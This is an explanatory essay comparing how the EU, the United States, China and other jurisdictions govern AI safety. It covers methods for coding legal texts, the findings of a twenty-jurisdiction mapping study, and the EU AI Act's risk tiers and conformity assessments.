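# Comparing how countries govern AI safety

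## What a regulatory philosophy is and why governments compare them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in different ways. In China, a company releasing a new chatbot must first register it with the authorities if they think it could shape public opinion, according to Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026). The European Union (EU) has an AI Act that requires the company to tell users they are talking to a machine. The Act also bans some AI systems and imposes heavier duties on others as the risk rises. The United States has no comprehensive national AI law. Its federal government runs a voluntary system in which developers can give officials up to 30 days of early access to their most powerful models, according to the news outlet eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026).

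Each of these arrangements reflects a regulatory philosophy, meaning a government's settled answers to a few basic questions: which harms matter most, who must prove that a system is safe, who decides, and what the government is willing to trade against safety. Officials rarely write these answers down in one place, so outsiders have to infer them from laws, speeches and enforcement habits. These inferences can be wrong in several ways.

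A single law is not a reliable guide to a government's regulatory philosophy. eNCA recounts that in 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order requiring companies building the strongest models to tell officials how those models performed in safety tests. President Donald Trump scrapped it within fifteen months, on the first day of his second term in January 2025, so the order did not reflect a settled American view. China has no single AI law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) therefore compares policy portfolios. A portfolio is all the official texts on AI that a jurisdiction (a country, a state or a union of states) has in place at a stated date.

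A country's strength in AI is also a poor guide to how strictly it regulates the technology. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, points out that China has demanding requirements and remains a leader in AI development, although people often assume that strict rules and a strong industry do not go together. One case is not enough to prove that strict rules never hold back an industry, but it does show that a country's rules can't be inferred from the quality of its models.

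A strict law is not always strictly enforced. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is famously strict on paper, but about 85% of complaints to national authorities were still undecided five years after it took effect. That figure comes from the campaign group noyb and is cited in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025) by Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Huq also cites a study which found that the law led companies to capture about a tenth less personal data, but that they could more easily identify and track the people whose data they still held.

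### Four distinctions in the law

Anyone who breaches a binding law, such as the AI Act, faces legal consequences like a fine or an order to stop. Guidance, which includes official advice, principles and voluntary frameworks, carries no penalty of its own. The accord that Trump signed with the heads of large AI companies on 29 September 2026 is not legally binding, although it includes measures that a statute might: internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

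The word "regulation" can also refer to voluntary guidance. The British government's 2023 "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" contained no legally binding requirements, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that such language can make citizens think the rules protecting them are stricter than they are. Guidance still deserves attention because it often precedes binding law. The EU issued ethics guidelines in 2019 and a binding act five years later, and the September accord leaves room for lawmakers to write its steps into law.

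Technical standards are harder to classify as binding or voluntary. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) explains that a company following the European standards for AI will be legally presumed to comply with the AI Act, so a voluntary standard can still decide a case. The same paper calls China's domestic standards mandatory, while Chee lists non-binding standards among China's tools. Both can be right because China issues both kinds, so each standard has to be checked individually.

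A second distinction is when the rules apply. Before-release (ex ante) rules set requirements that a developer must meet before a system reaches users, much as a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a medicine. China's registration requirement is an example. After-harm (ex post) rules work through liability, when an injured person sues, or through enforcement, when an agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission acts against an unfair practice. An injured person who sues usually has to show that the system caused the harm and that somebody was at fault, which is hard when even experts struggle to explain what the system did.

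The American early-access scheme imposes no duty, although it resembles a before-release rule. The June 2026 order behind it expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Rules also differ in breadth. Horizontal rules cover AI across the economy, while sectoral rules cover one field. The AI Act is horizontal, but the maker of an AI-based medical device must also follow the EU's medical device rules. American agencies have tended to work by sector. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has explained how the 1970 Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a company uses AI to refuse someone credit, housing or a job. Horizontal rules leave fewer gaps but can be slow to fit a new product, while sectoral rules adapt more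 easily but leave protection uneven across fields.

Finally, lawmakers can regulate AI models or their uses. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged US senators to regulate specific uses rather than the technology itself, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024. The first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, also focused mostly on uses. It proposed banning some of them, such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour. European lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for many products.

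The case for rules on models is that some dangers exist before anyone has settled on a use, as with a model that can carry out powerful cyberattacks. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws' requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Biden's order identified such models by the amount of computation used to train them, and applied a reporting duty above a set threshold. The disagreement is partly about where risk comes from. Montgomery's position will seem natural to someone who thinks a capable model is only as dangerous as its user, but not to someone worried about theft or loss of control.

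Almost every jurisdiction sits on both sides of all four distinctions. What a comparison can usually establish is which way it leans.

### Five questions to ask of any government

The legal distinctions describe the tools governments use. Asking the same five questions about each government helps identify the philosophy behind those tools.

1. Which harms come first? The lists overlap more than one might expect. Chinese rules in force since July 2026 try to curb emotional dependence on AI companions, and the European Commission proposed something similar for children two months later. The order of priority differs more. China's list of prohibited content gives a prominent place to threats to national security, while European law defines high-risk systems by the danger to health, safety or fundamental rights.

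2. Who must show that a system is safe? The burden can fall on the developer before release or on the injured person afterwards. It also matters who checks the developer's work. Huq relays a criticism by the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung that the AI Act relies on companies' own judgements of risk, or on standards bodies that industry dominates. A developer that assesses itself carries a lighter burden than one that faces an outside examiner, even where the law places the duty on the developer in both cases.

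3. Who decides? The answer may be a single powerful regulator, a set of existing agencies, the courts, or a company's own board. In federations and unions it is often unclear which level of government has the last word, and the White House and the American states are fighting over exactly that.

4. What happens when the evidence is unclear? A precautionary government holds a product back until someone shows that it is safe. A permissive one lets it out and waits for signs of harm. Official language helps less here than one would hope. *EADC* (2026), a study that tests language models against Chinese and European law, characterises the Chinese approach as "inclusive and prudent", a phrase that fits almost any policy. China's premier, Li Qiang, has warned that the world could lose control of frontier technologies if governments move too slowly, yet analysts at the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom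 eNCA quotes, place a general pause outside mainstream Chinese policy.

5. What does the government trade against safety? Sometimes it answers directly. When Trump signed the June order, the White House explained that it was not overseeing AI models because doing so "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", a statement that King & Spalding quote in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Elsewhere one has to watch what gives way under pressure. European companies complained that the AI Act would stifle innovation, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

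### Rights, market and state

Many comparisons start from the simple view that Europe is rights-driven, America is market-driven and China is state-driven. The best-known statement of this view is *Digital Empires* (2023) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia. The book covers the whole digital economy, including privacy, online speech and competition law.

In Bradford's account, American policy protects free speech and the incentive to innovate, and has the government step in mainly for national security. China's government wants technological dominance, social harmony and control over what citizens say to one another. The EU puts fundamental rights and a fair marketplace first, and holds that governments must intervene to secure them. Critics blame the American model for surveillance by companies and the Chinese one for censorship, and some trace Europe's shortage of technology giants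 to its protective rules.

The label is now used well beyond the book. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia AI, cited Bradford's three models at one of the Senate hearings. Academic reviews now attach legal distinctions to the models. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026) calls the EU precautionary and ex ante, the United States sectoral and ex post, and China state-centric and mandatory. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) summarizes each philosophy in a few words in a table, though it adds that America's direction is now contested.

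Bradford claims that each government falls back on its founding principle when a trade-off gets hard, though America sometimes overrides markets and Europe sometimes overrides rights. The American federal record in 2026 fits this claim rather well. Voters grew anxious about AI, new AI models showed serious hacking ability, and the White House responded with a voluntary testing scheme and a voluntary accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the country will stick to self-regulation.

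Huq is less convinced by these models. The American government has intervened heavily in its technology industry, most recently through a 2022 law with about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing. The treaties that began European integration in the 1950s were about economics and did not mention individual rights. Huq describes the difference between American and European privacy law as one of "emphasis, not kind". He finds the Chinese model the most accurate, because the state uses digital surveillance so widely for political control. But he also cites research by the legal scholar Mark Jia finding that China's privacy laws respond to public anger over the abuse of data.

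A subsidy for a chip factory has little to do with who must prove that an AI model is safe, so Bradford's reading of American regulation can withstand the objection about subsidies. The American states are a bigger problem for it. Huq faults *Digital Empires* for not discussing governments below the national level, and three large states now have their own frontier-model laws. "Market-driven" is therefore a poor description of the country, though a fair one of the current White House.

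The claim behind the label is also hard to test, as Huq observes, because a defender can accept any counterexample and reply that the models describe only central tendencies. The three words do not measure the same thing either, since "rights" names something to protect, whereas "market" and "state" name who decides. None of them specifies what a government does when the evidence is unclear, and the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have no obvious place among them.

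### Who uses the comparisons

Legislators look abroad for provisions to borrow or avoid. Brazil's AI bill takes its risk tiers from the European model. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that resembled the EU's AI Act in style, then replaced it with a narrower one after complaints from industry and pressure from the federal government. Legislators therefore need to know what happened to a rule after it passed, as well as what it says. Chinese scholars also study foreign laws for this purpose. *2026全球AI立法大变局* (Liu Zhong and Li Weimin, 2026), an essay on the year's changes in AI law, surveys the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for lessons that Chinese lawmakers could use. It finds that principles are converging but the ways of carrying them out are diverging.

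Two governments can agree to the same principle and mean different things by it. Negotiators care less about a clause's wording than about which positions the other side will still hold in five years. They also have to distinguish technical disagreements from strategic ones. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites a warning that China, the EU and the United States each try to shape international AI standards to suit their own interests.

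Companies need an exact list of duties and their dates, and a government's regulatory philosophy helps them mostly in guessing its next rule. EU rules can apply to a provider based anywhere if it offers its system in the EU, so one product may have to satisfy several governments, whose demands can conflict. Comparisons also go out of date. The EU changed the schedule for several high-risk duties in 2026, so a company using a table from the previous year would prepare for the wrong deadlines.

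Researchers want categories that two people would apply in the same way, and some turn the results into scores. Their choices determine what a comparison includes. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* covers only binding rules, which keeps its comparison consistent but excludes any country that governs AI through principles alone. That suits its aim of helping trade unions and campaign groups tell real protection from promises. An exporter or diplomat who wants to know what British officials expect of an AI developer would need another source.

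## Choosing the texts to compare and coding them

Two people who compare the same governments can reach different conclusions because they read different documents. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* covers only binding rules. In 2024, Ziosi, Roberts and Guedes also included guidance in *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy*, because many governments preferred a lighter approach and a study of binding law would have missed them. Their report therefore covers Japan, Israel and Singapore, which *Comparing Apples to Oranges* would probably have excluded.

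Researchers should choose the texts openly and before they see the results. They usually start by stating the question, then choose the jurisdictions, fix a cutoff date and list the official texts. Next, they decide how to handle state-level law and foreign languages. They then code each provision by recording its features under fixed headings, and a second person codes it again.

For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the official texts of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. The paper is the fullest recent example of most of these steps.

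### Starting from a problem

Comparative lawyers have long known that legal rules can be more or less similar than their wording suggests. Their standard remedy is the functional method, which the German scholars Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz set out in a widely used textbook. The researcher starts from a practical problem that every legal system being compared must handle, describes it without using any one system's terms, and then looks for whatever each system uses to deal with it.

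A useful question for comparing countries is who outside the company must be told when an AI system causes serious harm, and how soon. This works better than asking whether a country has a "high-risk" category, because that category comes from European law.

The findings of Schwab and colleagues on incident reporting show how much the wording of a search matters, because a search only for AI laws would have found no reporting provisions in South Korea, India or Israel. The EU's AI Act includes a reporting duty, with deadlines and fines. South Korea also has a general AI statute, but it sets up no channel for reporting serious incidents. The nearest equivalent is guidance from the financial regulator, which asks financial companies to report at once any AI incident that might spread through the financial system. India's national computer emergency team includes AI-assisted attacks among the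 events that organisations should report within six hours. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises a suspicion.

However, the Korean, Indian and Israeli arrangements only partly substitute for the European one. The Korean guidance is voluntary and covers a single sector. A reporting channel borrowed from another field also keeps its original trigger, so even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. The researcher has to record each substitute's scope as well as its existence.

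Critics of the functional method object that it assumes governments face the same problems. Chinese rules on what chatbots may say, for example, are partly about national security and political order. A researcher who compares them with European rules against discrimination, using a neutral question about "harmful output", would be treating the two as rival solutions to one problem. The objection is a good one, but researchers can meet it without giving up the method by recording the purpose each government states for a rule alongside what the rule requires.

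### Jurisdictions and dates

The research question should decide which jurisdictions to include. Schwab and colleagues wanted to know how governments regulate powerful models that companies build elsewhere, so they left out the United States and China. They excluded a jurisdiction if any developer headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law, by 30 July 2026. France, the home of Mistral AI, and Canada, the home of Cohere, came closest to being excluded, but published estimates put both companies below the threshold.

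The final list is the EU, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Chile and Peru. The researchers aimed for a spread of regions and considered which languages they could read. They warn against generalising from the result. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which covers eight jurisdictions including China and the United States, gives a similar warning. A percentage from either study is weak evidence about countries outside its sample.

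A comparison needs a cutoff date, because without one it can combine rules that were never in force at the same time. In 2024, Ziosi and her co-authors had to describe South Korea from a bill that was not yet public, whereas the statute took effect in January 2026. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, and by the end of July Schwab and colleagues could find no South African text that met their criteria. Both 2026 studies state a cutoff date, 30 July for the twenty-jurisdiction mapping and 15 August for the eight-jurisdiction framework.

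### Why one famous law is a poor unit

The simplest way to list the texts is to take the best-known one from each place. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* did this for five jurisdictions and classified each text by eleven metrics:

- whether the text is law yet, whether it is new or adapts an older law, and how developed the surrounding digital law is;
- whom it reaches, how officials enforce it and what sanctions they can use;
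- what standards, audits and technical expertise support it, how far it follows international frameworks, and who had a say in drafting it;
- whether it acts before release or after harm, and whether it targets a technology or its uses.

These are sensible headings, and most would suit a larger study. But the paper was meant to compare enforceable rules, and of its five texts, only the EU's AI Act and China's 2023 measures on generative AI were law when it came out in 2025. Trump had revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act had stalled, apparently for good, and Brazil's AI bill had passed the Senate but not the lower house.

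A footnote in the paper reports the revocation and the stalled bill, and the appendix gives each text's status. But the main text still counts the United States among the places that had "officially adopted" a framework, which misleads readers who skip the footnote. The paper's defence is that a good taxonomy should outlast changes of government. This is a fair point, because a text without legal force can still illustrate a type of regulation. The order was included for its reporting duty, which made it a useful example of a rule aimed at technology, though it was no longer evidence of what American law required.

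A country's best-known AI law, even one still in force, may not contain all of its binding rules on AI. South Korea's AI statute is fairly comprehensive, but Koreans' rights over automated decisions come from a separate law on personal information. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, but Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None places a duty on companies that provide general-purpose models, so the usual view that Britain has no binding AI rules is correct only for those companies.

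The policy portfolios in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* avoid this problem if the researcher fixes their contents in advance. Before judging anything, the researcher makes an inventory of every text within the chosen scope that was in force or adopted by the cutoff, with its official title, date, legal status and a link or publication reference. The researcher also records which documents they searched, when, and with what terms. If a government later passes a law or abolishes an agency, the researcher creates a new version of the inventory and keeps the old one unchanged.

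Freezing the list guards against looking for one more document to improve the result of a country that did badly, which nobody does for countries that did well. It also lets another person repeat the exercise on exactly the same texts. Under this protocol, Order 14110 could not have entered an American portfolio dated 2025, and the Canadian bill would have stayed out because Parliament never adopted it. The protocol is still a proposal, and the proposed next step is for several independent evaluators to apply it to complete portfolios.

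### Deciding what counts

A portfolio creates the opposite danger, which is that everything gets in. Governments publish a great many documents that mention AI. Schwab and colleagues dealt with this through a scope test with eight steps, and its core is a choice between two routes. A text qualifies if it defines general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI. If it has no such definition, it can still qualify by containing working provisions that respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI. Those provisions must fall within at least one of four governance areas:

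- assessment of systemic risks, meaning dangers to a whole sector or society;
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them;
- prohibitions, together with the monitoring needed to detect breaches;
- reporting of serious incidents.

Two dangers count automatically as specific to general-purpose AI: loss of control over a system, and significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A text on any other danger needs a stronger link to general-purpose AI than a mention of ChatGPT in its preamble. Every text except a national strategy must also set out something that an identified person or body should do. The researchers excluded purely descriptive reports and expired texts. They also excluded defence and national security altogether, because governments often keep those rules secret and an outsider can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

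The test selected 101 texts but, surprisingly, excluded the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject. The convention failed because it deals with AI systems in general and mentions neither of the two dangers that qualify a text automatically. Excluding it makes sense in a study of general-purpose models but would not make sense in a study of human rights and AI, so anyone who borrows a list of texts should also check which research question it was compiled to answer.

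### State laws and translated texts

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* excludes state law from a federation's portfolio unless the researcher declares a different scope at the start. The portfolio for the United States is therefore federal, and the researcher either leaves out California and the other states or analyses them separately.

Whether a comparison includes local authorities can change a country's result. In the United Arab Emirates, Schwab and colleagues found binding provisions on general-purpose AI only in the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai, so the country has none if the free zone is excluded. In Australia, 13 of the 25 provisions on evaluation come from the state of New South Wales. The researchers list these local authorities in separate rows of the main table, so readers can see the results with and without them.

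The same problem arises above the national level, with EU law. The AI Act applies directly in France and Germany, so a study that counted it for the EU, France and Germany would count one law three times. But if only domestic texts are counted, France and Germany have fifteen provisions between them, none binding, and look almost unregulated even though they are among the more heavily regulated places in the sample. The main table therefore reports each country's domestic texts and separately notes the EU law that applies there.

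Translation causes subtler errors. None of the researchers on the mapping read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough to work in those languages. They used one AI model to translate, checked the result by translating it back with the help of a second model, and sent significant differences to a person. They kept the original wording beside the English so that others could check the translation. Ninety-eight of their records rely on translated text.

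Back-translation catches missing words and reversed meanings, but it is much worse at catching legal terms whose obvious English equivalent has a different effect. Sometimes even the best translation would mislead. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". A faithful English version would still call this "guidance", and a reader in London or Washington would take it for advice.

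### Turning a passage into a record

Coders break each provision into separate facts. For example, a 2025 resolution from Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts, requires public bodies in the judiciary to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. A coder would record the exact wording, the governance area (incident reporting), who carries the duty (a public authority), the deadline (72 hours) and the consequence of failure (an order to correct the problem).

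The coder also has to record the text's legal status, which this otherwise careful study does inconsistently for the Brazilian resolution. Its analysis counts the resolution as binding law, but its reference list labels it soft law, another term for guidance. The sample contains ten provisions on the administration of justice, all Brazilian. If all ten come from this resolution, relabelling it as soft law would cut the share of binding provisions in the whole sample from 22% to about 20%.

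Legal status and strength of wording need separate columns, because a single "strict or lenient" column would hide the cases where they differ. Schwab and colleagues found 94 provisions that impose a requirement in "must" language, and most of them are in texts that are not binding law. Gently worded texts can also carry serious consequences. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued its AI guidance as soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

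Most comparisons leave a blank where they have recorded no rule, which could mean that the country has no such rule or that nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues recorded a confirmed absence only after a complete search. A search was complete if they had used the same terms for every jurisdiction, checked official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of the relevant ministries and regulators, and shown the results to an outside expert who could name no further text. If they could not finish the search, they marked the area "coverage uncertain". *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* uses a similar label, "not scorable", when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Items with this label are left out of the average, and the result states what share of the items received a score. Treating them as absences would penalise a government for publishing in a language the researchers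 can't read.

The mapping contains 587 provision records, of which 382 are provisions and 205 are confirmed absences. Twenty jurisdictions and four governance areas make only 80 combinations, so the 205 absences cannot all be gaps in a country's law. Many must record that one text does not cover an area that another text from the same country may cover. The table of results by country shows the real gaps.

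An AI model located possible provisions and proposed an entry for each heading, and a researcher then checked every entry against the original text. This process produced 471 of the 587 records, including the translated ones, and people extracted the other 116 unaided. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. These are serious safeguards, but a person who sees a proposed answer may be inclined to accept it, and a checker who reviews what the model found can easily overlook what it missed.

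### Having a second person code the same texts

The standard safeguard is to have two people code the same provisions without seeing each other's answers, and then to measure how often they agree. Suppose two coders sort 100 provisions into binding and non-binding, with these invented results:

| | Second coder: binding | Second coder: non-binding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: binding | 20 | 8 | 28 |
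| First coder: non-binding | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 20 + 65 = 85 provisions, so their raw agreement is 0.85. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most of the provisions are non-binding, and two people who mostly answer "non-binding" will often match even if neither has read the text.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first coder says "binding" 28% of the time and the second 27%. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would say "binding" for 0.28 × 0.27 = 0.0756 of the provisions, and both would say "non-binding" for 0.72 × 0.73 = 0.5256. Together that makes 0.6012, so luck alone would produce agreement on about 60 provisions in 100. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond luck, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond luck:

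κ = (0.85 − 0.6012) / (1 − 0.6012) = 0.2488 / 0.3988 ≈ 0.62

The coders' agreement is about 62% of the way from chance to perfect. By a common rule of thumb, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so they only just qualify. The table shows that their agreement is weak on which provisions are binding. At least one coder called 35 provisions binding, but they agreed on only 20 of those.

The gap between the two measures grows as a category becomes rarer. If the coders still disagree on fifteen provisions but agree on only two binding and 83 non-binding ones, raw agreement is still 0.85, while kappa falls to about 0.13. Real data can be just as lopsided. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping are binding, so a coder who marked every provision "non-binding" would be right in about 96% of cases but miss all six binding ones.

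One of the invented coders would report that 28% of provisions are binding and the other 27%, although they disagree about fifteen individual provisions. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total, so an overall percentage can be fairly reliable even when a claim about one country's Article 30 is not.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* recommends calculating agreement before the coders discuss their differences, and keeping their original answers after they settle on a final one. For ordered categories it suggests a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. With three levels of legal force, a disagreement of one level would count half as much as a disagreement of two under linear weights, and a quarter as much under quadratic weights. The researcher has to report which weights they used, because the choice affects the kappa value.

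Too few studies report how often their coders agreed. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* resolved discrepancies in regular meetings, which makes the final table consistent but hides how often the coders disagreed at first. Schwab and colleagues required two researchers to validate any record marked as low confidence, and had no such records left when they published, but they give no agreement statistic. Their overall proportions are probably sound, but their classification of any particular provision is worth checking against the original text.

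### What the twenty-jurisdiction mapping found

The main finding is that governments address the same subjects with very different legal force. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU, with 26, and Brazil, with 18, account for more than half of the binding provisions. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

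| Governance area | How widely governments address it | Where the rules are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Sixteen jurisdictions | Fewer than a quarter of provisions send the assessment to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | 136 provisions | Six are binding, and most provisions let organisations test themselves |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern a use and 24 a capability | 56% say nothing about who would notice a breach |
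| Serious incident reporting | 27 provisions | Three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

The 22% figure needs careful interpretation because the other 78% includes both bills that parliaments in Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil have not yet passed and guidance that governments never meant to make binding. A few votes could turn the bills into law. The researchers also generally made one record for each section of a text, so a long guideline can produce more records than a short but strong statute. They say the counts show where the rules are dense, not where they are strong.

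Definitions vary just as much. Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something close to it at least once, for a total of 52 definitions. More than two thirds of these leave out the ability to perform many different tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. The most common term is "generative AI", which describes what a model produces. Binding texts are the least likely to define their subject, and fifteen of the twenty have no definition. Two binding laws set different numerical thresholds. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher and comes with two further conditions, so a model between the two thresholds meets only the EU's.

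According to the paper's abstract, the EU is the only jurisdiction in the sample that imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. But in the detailed analysis, Schwab and colleagues count two such duties, one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the other in Article 30 of South Korea's statute. The safer conclusion is that these duties are extremely rare and that South Korea may have one.

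The EU has the most complete set of rules in the mapping, but this result needs the most caution. Schwab and colleagues admit that they based their definitions and thresholds partly on the AI Act, along with work by the OECD and the G7, and that the Act is also one of the texts they measured. The EU's high marks therefore reflect the framework's origins as well as the content of European law. They tried to limit the bias by setting a lower bar for systemic risk than the EU does and by accepting definitions of narrower classes such as generative AI.

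They also repeated the main analysis without the twelve texts that had qualified only through a definition of that narrower kind, and the overall pattern held. That addresses the worry that they had included too many texts, but not whether lawyers trained in another tradition would have picked the same four areas. A team in Seoul or Nairobi could test this by drawing up its own list of problems and coding the same 101 texts again.

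## The European Union: legal duties set by level of risk

The text of the AI Act is a better guide to how European legislators think than the EU's high marks in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping. The legislators gave their reasons in the Act's recitals (numbered introductory paragraphs), where they answered several of the five questions quite directly.

### A product law that also protects rights

According to the first recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the law's purpose is to improve the EU's single market while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The recital lists the market first, despite the law's reputation for putting rights first, partly because the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the Act rests mainly on a treaty article about the single market. A second article, on personal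 data, supports only a few rules, such as those on police use of face recognition.

The other, practical reason is that some member states were considering their own AI laws, and a company might have faced different rules in each country. The Act therefore bars member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless it expressly allows them. It allows them for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

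Legislators took the procedure from EU product law, which already covers toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer must show that a product meets the legal requirements, then attach the CE mark found on most European appliances, before selling it. The AI Act applies the same steps to software. The "provider", usually the developer, has most of the duties, while the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, has fewer.

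Rights fit into this scheme less easily than safety does, because a laboratory can test the strength of a lift cable but not whether the police should scan a crowd for one suspect. The legislators made many of these judgements in advance, in lists of banned and high-risk uses. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a study of the bans, calls this a "top-down approach to risk". The legislators also added two rights that go beyond product safety, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises. People affected by an AI system can complain to the supervising authority, and they can obtain an explanation of individual decisions based on the high-risk systems in the Act's list of uses.

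### From banned practices to frontier models

Article 5 bans certain practices. One of the eight original bans, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, covers software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings, emotion recognition is high-risk rather than banned, so its tier depends on the use as much as on the technology.

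The ban on police scanning faces live in public places has exceptions. Police may do so to find a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, if national law permits it and a judge or independent authority approves. In an emergency, they can start scanning first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, says the banned practices "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values", which is too strong for at least this one.

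The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates and subjects to outside checks, such as certain medical devices. A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes biometrics, recruitment and the administration of justice. Annex III covers programs that rank job applicants, so the provider of such a program must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after sale. A provider who believes that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk can classify it as not high-risk, but must document the reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

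Transparency duties apply to systems that might mislead people. The provider of an image generator, for example, must mark its output so that software can detect that a machine made it.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, however the models are later used. For example, the provider of a language model that other firms use to build customer-service tools must document the model, give those firms the information they need and have a policy for complying with copyright law. A frontier model that could help with serious cyberattacks is likely to count as carrying systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

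Duties under the Act can accumulate, so it is a little misleading to draw the tiers as a pyramid with the bans at the top, as guides to the Act often do (*EU AI Act prohibited practices* is one example). If a company builds its applicant-ranking program on a frontier model, the company and the model's provider each have their own duties. If the program also chats with applicants, the company must make sure they know they are talking to a machine.

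### Who checks a high-risk system

A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before release, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider carries it out alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for design, testing and correction, meets the Act's requirements.
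2. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The developer of the applicant-ranking program therefore bears the burden of proof and also judges whether it has met it. Smuha and Yeung's complaint about self-assessment, which Huq relays, is accurate for most of Annex III. The Commission can later require outside checks for these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified examiners.

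The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out a different rule for biometric systems. A provider that has fully applied the relevant technical standards may assess itself or use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to examine products. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, the provider generally has to use a notified body. The notified body reviews the documentation and the quality management system, which it continues to supervise after approval. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure the product already required, with the AI requirements added.

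A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. A system that keeps learning after release can change without a new assessment if the provider planned and documented that kind of change at the start.

Technical standards matter because the Act's own requirements are general. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. At the Commission's request, European standards organisations write the tests and procedures for meeting such requirements, and a provider who follows them is legally presumed to comply. Much of what the Act will require in practice therefore depends on standards that legislators did not write, several of which were late.

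### The Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models had duties before any such standards existed. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, serves in place of those standards. Under the first of its three chapters, signatories complete a standard form documenting each model. Under the second, on copyright, they adopt a policy that includes respecting machine-readable requests not to collect a website's content. The third chapter is the most demanding and applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories agree to write a safety and security framework, decide in advance what level of risk they would find unacceptable, test their models against that level and report the results to the AI Office. They must consider risks including loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and help with chemical or biological weapons.

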